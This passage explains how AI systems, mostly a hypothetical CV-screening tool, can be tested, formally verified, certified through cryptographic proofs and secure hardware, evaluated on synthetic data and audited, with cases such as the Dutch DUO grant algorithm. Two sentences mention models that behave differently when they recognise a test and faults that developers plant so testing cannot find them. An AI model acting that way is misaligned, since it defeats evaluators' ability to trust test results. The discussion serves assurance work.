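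Waymo also combines all its software versions in these statistics, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. The combined figures are a sensible way to judge the service as a whole, but they do not establish how safe the latest version is. Similarly, two years of good results with a CV tool are weaker evidence about the current tool if the maker replaced the model last month.

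### Tests that resemble use

All these calculations assume that the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs the system will receive in use. Littlewood and Strigini state this condition and add that the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to the other.

The certifier's 300 clean tests of the CV tool therefore apply only to the population from which the 300 applications came, such as nurses in one city. Extra tests from the wrong population do not help, because they only make the estimate for that population more precise. Testing 300 versions of the same CV with different names also does not count as 300 independent tests of how the tool reads CVs.

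Waymo's data have the same limit. The company collected them in cities with little or no snow, and its comparison covers surface streets, not freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Although the results are good evidence about those roads, they are weak evidence about very different conditions, such as snowy mountain roads.

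A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, so the results may not show how it behaves in use. Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues also proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest developer can plant faults that no practical amount of testing will find.

### Proving a property for every input

A proof covers every case within its claim, including cases nobody tested, but the claim must be exact. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) also requires an exact claim in any argument that software is dependable, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

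Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Suppose a very simple CV tool calculates the score as

50 + 4 × max(0, years of experience − 2) − 3 × years out of work

The maker claims that every applicant with 5 to 10 years of experience and at most one year out of work scores at least 59. Experience adds the fewest points at 5 years, where it adds 12, and time out of work subtracts at most 3. The lowest possible score is therefore 50 + 12 − 3 = 59, so the claim holds for every applicant in the range, including those nobody has thought of.

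A neural network contains many units similar to the "max" in this formula. Each outputs zero when its input is negative (the unit is "off") and outputs the input unchanged when it is positive (the unit is "on"). For any one combination of on and off units, the rest is linear arithmetic, which a verifier, the program that searches for a proof, can check easily. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one at a time.

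Verifiers avoid most of this work by calculating a range for each unit, as in the example. If the ranges are narrow enough to prove the claim, the verifier stops. If not, it picks a unit, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases and tries again. The process ends with a proof, an input that violates the claim, or no answer because time ran out.

One of the first substantial applications was Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. They used it on experimental networks of 300 units each, built to prevent collisions between unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. The proof covers every combination of speeds, angles and distances in the specified range, which no number of test flights could do.

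Verifiers can now handle much larger networks, but mostly to prove narrower claims. The 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers, included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). For VGG-16, verifiers had to show that slight changes to a particular picture would not change the answer. The competition also still included the 300-unit aircraft networks. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGG-16, and writing down exactly what they should do is also much harder.

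For the CV tool, a useful claim might be that changing only the applicant's sex never changes the decision. If the model is small enough, a verifier could prove this for every possible application. But the claim could be true even if the impact ratio were 0.5. A tool that never receives the applicant's sex satisfies the claim automatically, yet it may still mark down career breaks, which are more common among women.

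Littlewood and Strigini raise two other general problems with proofs. First, a proof can contain an error, whether a person or a program wrote it. They expected better techniques to reduce this risk greatly, and independent proof-checking programs have done so. Second, a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In 1993, they thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. In 2009, however, a team in Australia completed a proof that the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, an operating-system kernel, did what the specification required. The proof still assumed that the hardware and the compiler worked correctly. A proof about a CV tool would leave more unproven, because no formal description of a good nurse exists.

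### A guarantee around one input

When a model is too large for formal verification, randomised smoothing can give a more limited guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It needs only the model's answers and works in three steps:

1. Take one input and make many copies, adding random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
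2. Run the model on every copy and use the most common answer, A, as the final answer.
3. Estimate *p*A, the probability that the model answers A on a noisy copy, and *p*B, the probability of the next most common answer. Then calculate the radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(*p*A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(*p*B) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

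The method works because the noisy copies of two similar inputs overlap. If the input changes by a distance *d*, the probability of A can fall no lower than Φ(1.28 − *d*/0.5), and the probability of B can rise no higher than Φ(−1.28 + *d*/0.5), whatever the model's internal structure. Both bounds equal 0.5 at a distance of 0.64, so A must remain more probable than B at any smaller distance.

The guarantee is that the final answer will stay the same for any change to this particular input with a length below 0.64, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose the CV tool measures experience in units of two years. If only experience changes, the decision stays the same for any change of less than about 1.28 years. If experience and test results both change by 0.4 units, the length is 0.57 and the guarantee holds, but if both change by 0.5, the length is 0.71 and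 the guarantee does not apply.

The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies of the input, so an employer who uses the original model without the noise isn't covered. It also doesn't mean the answer is correct. A tool that rejects everybody has an unlimited radius, because no change to the input alters its answer. And distance makes little sense for the words of a CV, where replacing "passed" with "failed" is a small edit with a large effect.

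This guarantee is also subject to sampling error, because *p*A has to be estimated from samples. If the model gives answer A on all of 300 noisy copies, then by the rule of three *p*A is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.5 and all the remaining probability given to B, the radius is 1.16. If the model gives A on all of 3,000 copies, the radius increases only to about 1.55. A larger σ would also increase the radius, but too much noise makes the model's answers worse.

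Cohen and colleagues obtained answers that were both correct and guaranteed within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues later raised this to 71% by removing the noise with one large model before classifying the picture with another. The two models together had about 860 million parameters, so size is less of an obstacle for this method than for formal verification. But the radius is small. A picture of the usual size consists of about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each by about a third of a step on a 256-level brightness scale.

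### Proving which model is running

Even a sound test or proof is of little use to an applicant if the company shows the certifier one model and runs another. The company could publish its model so that anyone could check for a switch, but competitors could then copy it. It can instead use cryptography to prove that the two models are the same without revealing the model.

The company first publishes a short digital fingerprint, called a commitment, calculated from the model's parameters and some secret random data. The company cannot later find a different model with the same fingerprint, and outsiders cannot work out the parameters from it. The certifier examines the model and records the fingerprint in the certificate. When the tool scores an applicant, the company adds a zero-knowledge proof that the model with that fingerprint produced the score from the applicant's CV. Anyone can check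 the proof without learning anything more about the model.

Many of these systems turn the calculation into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the checker picks a random point from about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, a false equation has almost no chance of passing. The checker can therefore run one or a few such checks instead of repeating the whole calculation.

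Producing the proof is the slow part. *zkLLM*, a 2024 paper by Haochen Sun and colleagues, reported that a proof for one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes to produce and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, the company Polyhedra reported a proving time of about 150 seconds per token, or fragment of a word, for a model with 8 billion parameters. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take more than eight hours to prove.

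A CV tool may use a much smaller model, and the company need not prove every score. It could commit to all its scores as it issues them, then prove that 300 of them, picked at random by the certifier, came from the certified model. If all 300 proofs are valid, the certifier can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that less than 1% of the scores came from some other model. The rule's assumption is easy to satisfy here because the certifier draws the sample from the tool's actual use.

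A company can also prove that a hidden model meets a fairness measure. *FairProof* (2024), by Chhavi Yadav and colleagues, does this for individual fairness, roughly the requirement that similar applicants get the same decision whatever their sex or race. Its proofs took minutes, but the networks were very small. A company could also commit to a set of past applications and prove that its model has an impact ratio above 0.8 on them. The proof would establish the arithmetic beyond reasonable doubt, but not that the applications were real or typical. A dishonest company could choose ones that gave a good result, so somebody independent would still have to supply or check the data.

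Secure hardware is an alternative that requires much less computation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in, and the certifier compares this with the fingerprint of the version it examined. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured the slowdown in 2024 on Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI. Protection slowed most typical language model queries by less than 7%, and slowed the largest models by almost nothing.

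The low overhead comes with a weaker guarantee, because users have to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that reads the data passing between processor and memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They extracted signing keys from a protected Intel system, and an attacker with such a key can falsely certify that a program is running. The attack requires physical access to the computer. If the maker of the CV tool runs it on its own servers, the company that the certifier wants to check is also best placed to carry out the attack.

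## Synthetic test datasets

A certifier who needs records of 300 qualified applicants from a small group, but can find only 50, might consider generating the rest. A synthetic test dataset consists of artificial records that a statistical model or simulation produces, usually after learning from real ones. Together, the records should resemble those of a real population. Most experience with synthetic data so far comes from medicine, where patient records are very useful but hard to get.

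### Why a regulator would want invented patients

The usual reason for testing on synthetic data is privacy. A company that makes software for predicting heart attacks has to test it on the records of thousands of patients, and the law limits who may see them. Deleting the names does not always help, because a rare disease can identify a patient. Synthetic data can also supply scarce cases. If a hospital has treated four pregnant women with a particular heart defect, a generator can produce four hundred similar records, although they may not be realistic.

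Arvanitis, White and colleagues (2021), in *A Method for Machine Learning Generation of Realistic Synthetic Datasets*, add a reason that matters more for certification. Even a maker with excellent data cannot easily convince a regulator who has no access to them, so the two need a common dataset. A regulator could keep an artificial population that no vendor had trained on and test every product against it, just as every bicycle helmet is tested against the same anvil. Arvanitis and colleagues set a demanding standard for such data: a test on them should lead to the same conclusions as a test on real patients, with the same confidence.

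### How the UK regulator made its datasets

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, has created two synthetic patient datasets, one for cardiovascular disease and one for COVID-19. It based both on anonymised GP records from the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a research service it co-sponsors. Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain the method in *Generating high-fidelity synthetic patient data for assessing machine learning healthcare software*, using cardiovascular disease as their example.

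They started with 122,328 real patients over the age of 16 and 23 facts about each, such as age, smoking, blood pressure and any history of stroke or heart attack. From these records, software worked out a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which facts depend directly on which others. Each fact has its own set of probabilities, which depend only on the facts that point to it, known as its parents. Multiplying them gives the probability of a complete patient:

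p(patient) = p(fact 1 | its parents) × p(fact 2 | its parents) × … × p(fact 23 | its parents)

The computer invents a patient by following the arrows. It might draw an age, then draw a blood pressure from the range found among people of that age, and continue until the record is complete. It can also fix some facts in advance, for example to produce only women or only people over 65.

Doctors can read the diagram and object to it, which they could not do with a neural network. Experts can delete a link they know to be false or add one that is missing. Most of the strong links were familiar, such as the one between age and blood pressure. A link between region and impotence was surprising, as was the lack of a clear link between blood pressure and treatment for high blood pressure.

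Missing values also need care. Cholesterol was missing for 88% of patients, and a gap can be informative because doctors tend to test the people they worry about. Deleting incomplete records visibly changed the age distribution, so the team made "missing" a possible value in the network. In another version, they added six hidden variables to represent unrecorded influences.

The team then checked fidelity, meaning how closely the artificial patients match real ones. None of the 18 categorical facts, taken individually, differed significantly between the two groups. Combinations matched less well, with no significant difference for 75% of pairs, 67% of triples and 59% of sets of four. Tucker and colleagues say that two samples of real patients do not match significantly better, although a test at the 5% level should find no significant difference in about 95% of such comparisons. The worse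 match for larger combinations is a concern because software that predicts heart attacks may use all the facts at once. More reassuringly, three fairly simple prediction models produced similar accuracy curves on real and artificial patients.

To assess privacy risk, the team measured how closely the artificial patients' records matched those of real patients. Between 0.8% and 1.6% of the artificial records were identical to a real one. Many healthy young non-smokers have the same record, so an exact match does not necessarily identify anyone. An artificial patient who closely resembles one unusual person is a greater risk. The team found between 13 and 53 of these in each of its samples, which ranged from 100,000 to two million patients. Whoever releases the data can remove them, but medical software often most needs testing on unusual patients.

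### Whether a device has ever passed on them

CPRD (2020) released the cardiovascular dataset, with 499,344 artificial patients, in June 2020. In its announcement, *New synthetic datasets to assist COVID-19 and cardiovascular research*, MHRA said both datasets would help companies "validate their innovative new AI and medical devices". No public report appears to show that anyone has approved a device on the basis of either dataset. Makers do not have to publish their technical files, so some may have used the data without saying so. But CPRD calls the cardiovascular dataset a proof of concept.

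The documented uses are in research. *Identifying and handling data bias within primary healthcare data* used both datasets to test a method for handling bias. It reports 779,546 patients in the COVID-19 dataset, while HDR UK Gateway's *CPRD COVID-19 Symptoms and Risk Factors Synthetic Dataset* lists 4,173,000, possibly for a later version. The developers of *rcprd*, a software package for handling CPRD records, tested it on a simpler artificial dataset. Size mattered more than realism for their test, so they copied the files 250 times.

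Arvanitis and colleagues at the University of Warwick and NHS Digital aimed more directly at certifying health software. They used generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network generates records, another classifies records as real or generated, and training them against each other improves both. Their six experiments used English hospital and emergency records and an American intensive-care database. The basic version missed one category entirely, and another handled numbers badly. A third did well enough for the team to add diagnosis codes and laboratory tests, by which time a training run took 12 hours instead of 10 minutes.

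The artificial data had very similar statistics to the real data. But the team's safety assessment had concluded that a regulator would also need evidence that the data faithfully represent clinical knowledge, such as how common each condition is. The team left this evidence outside the paper's scope, and the work remained a proof of concept.

The MHRA returned to the subject in 2024–25 in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies and the regulator try out methods together. According to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, Philips had a large language model write artificial radiology reports to test a tool that summarises such reports. Two radiologists compared 20 artificial reports with the originals. One could not tell them apart, but the two sets of scores showed almost no agreement, so the scores are poor evidence of the artificial reports' quality.

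Philips used another language model to grade the summaries because people could not read them all. The radiologists accepted its score for accuracy in 105 of 140 judgements and its score for completeness in 91. The model favoured summaries that made recommendations, even inappropriate ones such as surgery that a radiologist would not normally suggest. The exercise explored methods and did not approve anything. According to the *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, the sandbox's next round concentrated on three other problems.

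### When invented patients beat real ones

Suppose a diagnostic tool detects 80% of the patients who have a disease, so its sensitivity is 0.8, and the regulator has records of 50 such patients from a minority group. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is

√(0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.057

For 10,000 synthetic patients, the same formula gives 0.004, which suggests 14 times the precision, but the formula accounts only for random sampling error. If the generator makes the disease slightly too easy to detect, that bias affects all 10,000 patients, and generating more does not reduce it. If the bias is *b*, the typical total error is √(*b*² + 0.004²), which is smaller than 0.057 only if *b* is below about 0.056.

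The regulator cannot tell from the synthetic data how large *b* is. It could estimate *b* by comparing them with the 50 real patients, but the estimate would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.11 either way, twice the bias it needs to detect. With 200 real patients, the margin would shrink to about 0.055. But the standard error of the real data would then be only 0.028, so the generator's bias would have to be half as large for the synthetic data to be worth using. Adding real data reduces the margin of error and the acceptable bias by the same factor.

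The generator may also have learned from those same 50 patients. If the tool happened to detect only 36 of them, a rate of 0.72, synthetic data from a generator that copied them perfectly would also give a rate of about 0.72, but with an apparent error of less than 0.005. For the same reason, the rule of three does not apply to thousands of synthetic tests without a failure. A generator can improve on the 50 only by using information from elsewhere, such as how the disease appears in thousands of other patients. This helps if the disease appears similarly in the minority group.

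Synthetic records can sometimes make estimates of a tool's performance on small groups more accurate. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) introduced 3S Testing, a method in which a generator learns from the entire real test set and then produces extra records for the small group. The researchers tried it on five medical and financial datasets, each time holding back a much larger set of real records to serve as the truth. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as black men or young women, the synthetic estimates of performance were wrong by 11.9 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for estimates from the real test records alone. Even with the smaller error, a tool with a true accuracy of 80% could appear to have 68% or 92%.

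They also studied distribution shift, a difference between the data a system is tested on and the data it is used on. They trained seven kinds of cancer model on American patients and estimated how accurate each would be for British ones, using information about some of the British patients' characteristics. The average error in these estimates was 0.023, compared with 0.258 when they assumed accuracy would be the same in both countries. The method assumes that everything else about the patients depends on these characteristics in the same way in both countries. This was apparently close enough to true here, but nobody would know that beforehand.

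3S Testing can also train several generators and use the differences between their results as an error bar. In the experiments, these error bars contained the true value more often than those of the standard methods. But generators trained on the same records can make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the result is accurate. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method may fail when there are only a handful of real cases.

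### Fairness audits without the real records

An auditor who wants to compare how a tool treats different ethnic groups needs data that a company may be unwilling to share or may never have collected. Three papers from 2025 describe attempts to replace the missing data with synthetic records.

Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, propose that the auditor receive the real data once, make a differentially private synthetic version and destroy the original so that hackers cannot steal it later. Differential privacy means adding enough random noise that the output would be almost as likely if any one person's record were absent. A number called ε limits how much that likelihood can change, and a smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

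They compared six fairness measures on real and synthetic data for five models. The table shows some of the worst results, each given as a gap between women and men. Adult is a dataset from the 1994 US census used to predict income, and COMPAS contains the criminal defendants' records used in the dispute over the program of the same name.

| Data and model | Gap in | Real data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
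| Adult, random forest | Selection rate | 0.193 | 0.011 |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | Selection rate | 0.172 | 0.005 |
| Adult, logistic regression | PPV | 0.346 | 0.031 |
| COMPAS, random forest | False positive rate | 0.025 | 0.080 |

An auditor with a limit of 0.1 would pass all four models on the synthetic data, although three of them fail on the real data. Yuan and Wang are more positive because the average difference between the real and synthetic values of the six measures stayed below 0.1 for every model. That threshold is easy to meet, because for the random forest on the Adult data, where the average difference was 0.078, an auditor who ignored the data and recorded zero for every measure would have averaged 0.092, also below 0.1.

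One likely cause is that their generator kept only the strongest links between pairs of facts to save computing time. It also could not preserve any link with the tool's decisions, because the auditor makes the data before seeing the tool. Yuan and Wang report that the results improved when they forced the generator to keep the link between the protected group and the true outcome.

*P2NIA*, short for privacy-preserving non-iterative auditing, deals with the missing decisions by having the audited company make the data. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, set out six steps:

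1. The auditor tells the company how many records it wants and which group to protect.
2. The company runs its model on its own data and records the decisions.
3. It trains a generator on the result, or prepares to add noise to the real records.
4. It produces the number of records the auditor asked for.
5. It hands them over.
6. The auditor calculates the fairness measures.

They involve the company because an outsider often tests a model on the wrong population. They trained a model to predict incomes in California, where the gap in selection rates between men and women was only 0.01. When they audited it using data on people from other states, their estimate of the gap was off by about 0.13 on average. If the largest gap allowed were 0.2, data from any of six states, including Utah and Wyoming, would have led the auditor to the wrong verdict.

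With ε set to 10, the synthetic versions of *P2NIA* estimated three fairness measures much more accurately than an outside audit did. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the outside auditor chose every characteristic at random, as if each were equally common, while a real auditor would at least consult a census. An ε of 10 also gives weak privacy protection, since one person's record may change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The estimates became less accurate at smaller values of ε.

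*P2NIA* assumes that the company is honest, which is a more basic problem for certification. The maker of a biased CV tool could run a fairer model in step 2 or leave out applicants whose results would reveal the bias. The cryptographic commitments described earlier could expose a switched model, but not missing applicants.

When a company holds no data on ethnicity or sex, an auditor can try joining two datasets. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), which builds on 3S Testing, gives the example of a bank that has its customers' occupations and savings, and a census that records occupation and race. The two datasets are linked by occupation. In the simplest version, the computer draws an occupation, then draws savings and a loan outcome from the bank's records for that occupation, and a race from the census figures for it.

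The study split three real datasets into overlapping halves and rebuilt them with three methods, producing 18 synthetic datasets. Their fairness results were often very close to those from the real data. For the Adult dataset, the best result for the ratio of selection rates between women and men was off by only 0.002. Errors were larger for age in a German credit dataset. But both halves of each dataset came from the same people, which would not be true of a bank's data and a census. Some of the facts connecting the halves were also unusually informative, such as "relationship" in the Adult data, whose values include "husband" and "wife".

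The simplest version assumes that, within an occupation, membership of a protected group is unrelated to any other characteristic. Suppose 50 male and 50 female nurses apply for a job, and the CV tool rejects everyone who has had a career break. If 20 of the women and 5 of the men have had one, the tool selects 60% of the women and 90% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.67. Because of the assumption, the joined dataset would spread the 25 career breaks evenly over both sexes, which would give a ratio of 1 and hide the bias.

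Ramineni and colleagues suggest that future work calculate the full range of results compatible with the two datasets. For these nurses, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 (if all the career breaks belong to one sex) to 1. This range is less useful than a single figure, but the two datasets don't support a more precise answer.

### How synthetic tests mislead

Generators represent small groups least accurately, because they learn common patterns and may give a rare group the features of the majority. Adding noise to protect privacy makes this worse. One table that Yuan and Wang use to illustrate their method contains 1,465 white women and 8 Asian women. Noise that hardly affects the first number can swamp the second. This is hard to avoid, because differential privacy is designed to hide individuals, and noise large enough to hide one person is also large relative to a group of eight.

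The generator can also share the errors of the system under test. If doctors often miss heart disease in women, their records will describe some ill women as healthy. Software trained on those records will repeat the mistake, and a generator trained on them will produce synthetic patients for whom the wrong diagnosis counts as correct. The CV tool has the same problem if recruiters' past decisions determine who counts as qualified.

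A test also loses its value once makers have seen the data. The MHRA's announcement recommended its datasets for both developing and testing algorithms, so a maker could train a product on the same synthetic patients later used to test it. Generating new patients for each test would help only partly, since a product can adapt to patterns in the generator's output. To keep the test independent, the regulator would have to withhold both the data and the generator and run the products itself.

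According to HDR Gateway's *CPRD Cardiovascular Disease Synthetic Dataset*, users cannot see the real records behind the artificial ones. If a device performs badly on the artificial records, its maker therefore has no direct way to find out whether the problem lies in the device or in the generator that produced the records.

The conflict between privacy and fidelity is easiest to calculate for the simplest option in *P2NIA*, in which the company reverses some entries at random. Suppose each entry records whether the CV tool selected a woman, and the company leaves it unchanged with probability *p* = e^ε/(e^ε + 1). For an ε of 1.1, *p* is 0.75. If the tool selected 40% of the women, about 45% of the entries read "selected" after the reversals (0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6). The auditor knows *p* and can calculate the original 40%, but the calculation doubles any chance error in the 45%. The auditor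 therefore needs about four times as many records for the same precision as with unaltered entries. For an ε of 0.1, *p* is only 0.525, and the auditor needs about 400 times as many.

These problems matter less when the test is meant to find a fault rather than estimate how often it occurs. If a CV tool crashes whenever an applicant lists no employer, a single invented CV can reveal the fault, even if the rest of the data is unrealistic.

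### What a British expert group would accept

In July 2025, an expert group convened by the MHRA and the PHG Foundation, a health-policy think tank, published its views on synthetic data as evidence for medical AI. *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device (AIaMDs)* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) states that its considerations are not official MHRA guidance. It deals mainly with tabular data, so artificial radiology reports like those from Philips fall outside its scope.

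Makers should say how heavily they rely on synthetic data, on a scale of four levels:

1. The synthetic data supplement a large real dataset.
2. They fill gaps in the real data with the help of expert knowledge or models of the underlying biology.
3. They extend limited real data by interpolation or similar techniques.
4. They are the main evidence, with no additional real data or expert adjustment.

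Reliance on synthetic data should generally fall as the risk of the device rises. In most cases, the evidence should not be purely synthetic unless the maker has a very strong justification. This caution has some credibility because one of the authors, Puja Myles, also worked on the method behind the MHRA's own datasets and has little obvious reason to understate their value.

When privacy and fidelity conflict, Reich and colleagues put fidelity first. They would avoid differential privacy and similar measures when generating the data and protect patients by restricting access instead. This suits a regulator with a secure computer system better than an auditor who wants to publish test data. PHG Foundation's *Synthetic data in health-related research* points out that developers who use synthetic data may still have a legal duty to consider privacy.

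Most of the document consists of questions about how the generator differs from the model under test, whether the synthetic data are independent enough of the training data, and what prevents leakage between training and testing. These questions address most of the failures described above, but the document sets no thresholds for passing. A maker has to show "sufficient fidelity", and the assessor has to decide whether a match on 59% of four-way combinations is sufficient.

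Reich and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will remain when a device goes on sale, and encourage makers to collect data on its real performance over the five years until recertification. Such data could reveal the generator's bias *b*, but only after doctors had started using the device on patients.

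## How algorithm audits work

Once an algorithmic system is in use, auditors outside the company can examine how it affects real applicants, patients or claimants, and they don't need a standard or a pass mark to begin. A certifier checks a system against its scheme's criteria, but an auditor can start with an open question, such as why a tool keeps rejecting the same kind of person, and can publish a fault that no committee had thought to test for.

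### Investigations and criterion audits

Suppose several women tell a reporter that employers using the same CV-screening tool rejected them after a career break. The reporter sends those employers pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the break, and finds that the CVs with a break rarely lead to an interview. The reporter can publish this result without saying how large a difference in interview rates would have been acceptable. But the women who contacted the reporter are not a random sample, so the reporter cannot establish how many applicants missed out on interviews because of a break. Finding no difference would have been only a weak reason to trust the tool.

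*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* describes a much more formal kind of audit, the criterion audit, modelled on the audit of company accounts. An independent auditor decides whether a system meets published requirements taken from a law or standard, in five steps:

1. The auditor finds out what the system consists of and how the company uses it.
2. The company submits documents as evidence for each requirement.
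3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report that gives the result for each requirement and an overall opinion.
5. The auditor issues a certificate that records the outcome.

The auditor could also test the system directly. The framework instead recommends that the company run the tests and the auditor verify them, because this costs less and because auditors may find it hard to judge their own tests impartially. It lists a greater risk of rubber-stamping as a drawback.

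Under its requirements for hiring software, written for New York City's audit law, the maker of the CV tool would have to define its data and outcomes and disclose impact ratios, put someone with real influence over the product in charge of addressing bias, and assess the risks. These parts are meant to inform each other. For example, if the risk assessment finds that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should check whether the impact ratio accounts for this.

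However, none of the main requirements sets a minimum impact ratio, so the maker of a biased tool could pass, as it could under ISO/IEC 42001. The framework comes from BABL AI, a firm that has used it to audit clients and so has an interest in this kind of audit. BABL AI does not count outside investigations as audits in the conventional sense, because investigators lack proper access to the system, but one of the best-documented cases in Europe began with investigators who had no access at all.

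### The Dutch student grants

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency DUO used a simple algorithm to look for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), it scored more than 350,000 students and gave higher risk scores to those who were younger, attended vocational education or lived near their parents. It did not use ethnic origin.

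In June 2023, journalists reported that DUO accused students from ethnic minorities of fraud noticeably more often than others. According to DutchNews.nl's *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024), they had spoken to 32 lawyers who had represented accused students in 376 cases. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that 98% of the court cases over reclaimed grants involved students with a migration background. However, students who hire a lawyer are not a representative sample of the students DUO checked.

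The accounting firm PwC then confirmed the journalists' findings, and the government apologised in the spring of 2024. Until then, everyone had guessed students' origins from their surnames. Statistics Netherlands, which holds the population register data, soon gave actual figures to the foundation Algorithm Audit. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that they showed more discrimination than expected. The algorithm was twice as likely to label students with a non-European background "high risk" as students of Dutch descent. DUO's investigators then selected students for home visits by hand, choosing those with a migration background 6.2 times as often as the rest. Even among students whom the algorithm rated low risk, the ratio was 1.8.

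A certifier who examined only the algorithm would have missed the larger disparity, which arose when people acted on its output. The figures do not prove that the investigators were prejudiced. Statistics Netherlands pointed out that the investigators' instructions, such as not to visit student residences, could have caused some of the difference.

The government set aside €61 million to repay about 10,000 students. In April 2026 it announced a further €80 million in compensation, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*. About 12,000 students who had received home visits will get €500 each, and 10,000 who lost grants or faced other sanctions will get €2,000 each, according to DutchNews.nl's *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation*.

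A private company cannot ask a statistics office for its customers' origins. Holstege and colleagues therefore tried to find the disadvantaged students without that information. Their software starts with all students in one group, splits the group in which the risk labels vary most, and repeats this several times. It then tests the differences between the groups on students whose data it did not use for splitting. The group with the most high-risk labels contained many vocational students who lived near their parents.

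This matches the students who were harmed, but the result is less impressive than it seems because the algorithm used those same characteristics to assign the labels, so the software had largely rediscovered DUO's rule. Establishing that the rule fell hardest on students with a non-European background required the data on origin. Holstege and colleagues present the software as a starting point for experts, who still have to judge whether a difference amounts to discrimination.

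### What an auditor can conclude from each kind of access

The statisticians could measure the disparity that the journalists could only suspect, because the two groups had different evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) examines what auditors can learn from several kinds of access. For the CV tool, access could range from public material to conversations with its developers.

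An auditor with access only to public outputs can draw on the maker's brochures, employers' job pages and whatever rejected applicants choose to share. The auditor can use these to compare the maker's claims with applicants' experiences, but cannot calculate an impact ratio without knowing who applied.

An auditor with test accounts can submit applications from invented people, as the reporter did. If changing one detail consistently changes the result, that detail must matter somewhere in the hiring process. But the recruiter, not the tool, could be the cause, and an auditor can send only a limited number of applications before an employer notices.

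An auditor can query a hiring tool directly, without involving a recruiter, by submitting any CV and seeing its score. The auditor doesn't need to see how the tool works. Cen and Alur consider this access the minimum for a meaningful audit and compare it to crash-testing a car. Queries produce evidence about the finished system, reveal few trade secrets and let the auditor test cases that have not yet occurred. The auditor can also reuse the same test after the maker redesigns the model. But finding no fault in how the tool scores invented CVs does not show how it performs on real applicants.

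Decision logs can supply this if they record each applicant's result along with protected attributes such as sex and ethnicity. Group totals may also be enough. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits using only counts of its correct and incorrect decisions by group. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher report in *Access Denied* (2025) that the results served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. But logs usually don't show what causes a disparity. If the CV tool selects fewer women, the log alone may not show whether it penalises career breaks or part-time work.

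Auditors may find a possible cause of unfair results in the training data. If the data include few applications from women who were hired, a hiring tool may have learned little about what successful women's CVs look like. But developers can train many different models on the same data, and some will be fairer than others, so auditors cannot tell from the data how the finished tool behaves.

Auditors can spot a questionable design choice in code before anyone has measured its effects. Around 2017, part of Facebook's ranking system gave emotional "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of this choice might have made Facebook justify or drop it. But like the training data, code without the trained weights does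 not determine what the system will do.

An auditor who also has the weights can run the model independently, as often as necessary, and inspect its internal calculations. This is the strongest technical access, but companies guard it closely, and the auditor still needs proof that the weights belong to the model in use. The weights also don't show why the developers made their choices, which can matter in court because much of American law depends on intent. To learn those reasons, an auditor has to read internal documents or talk to staff.

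### An early trial built on interviews

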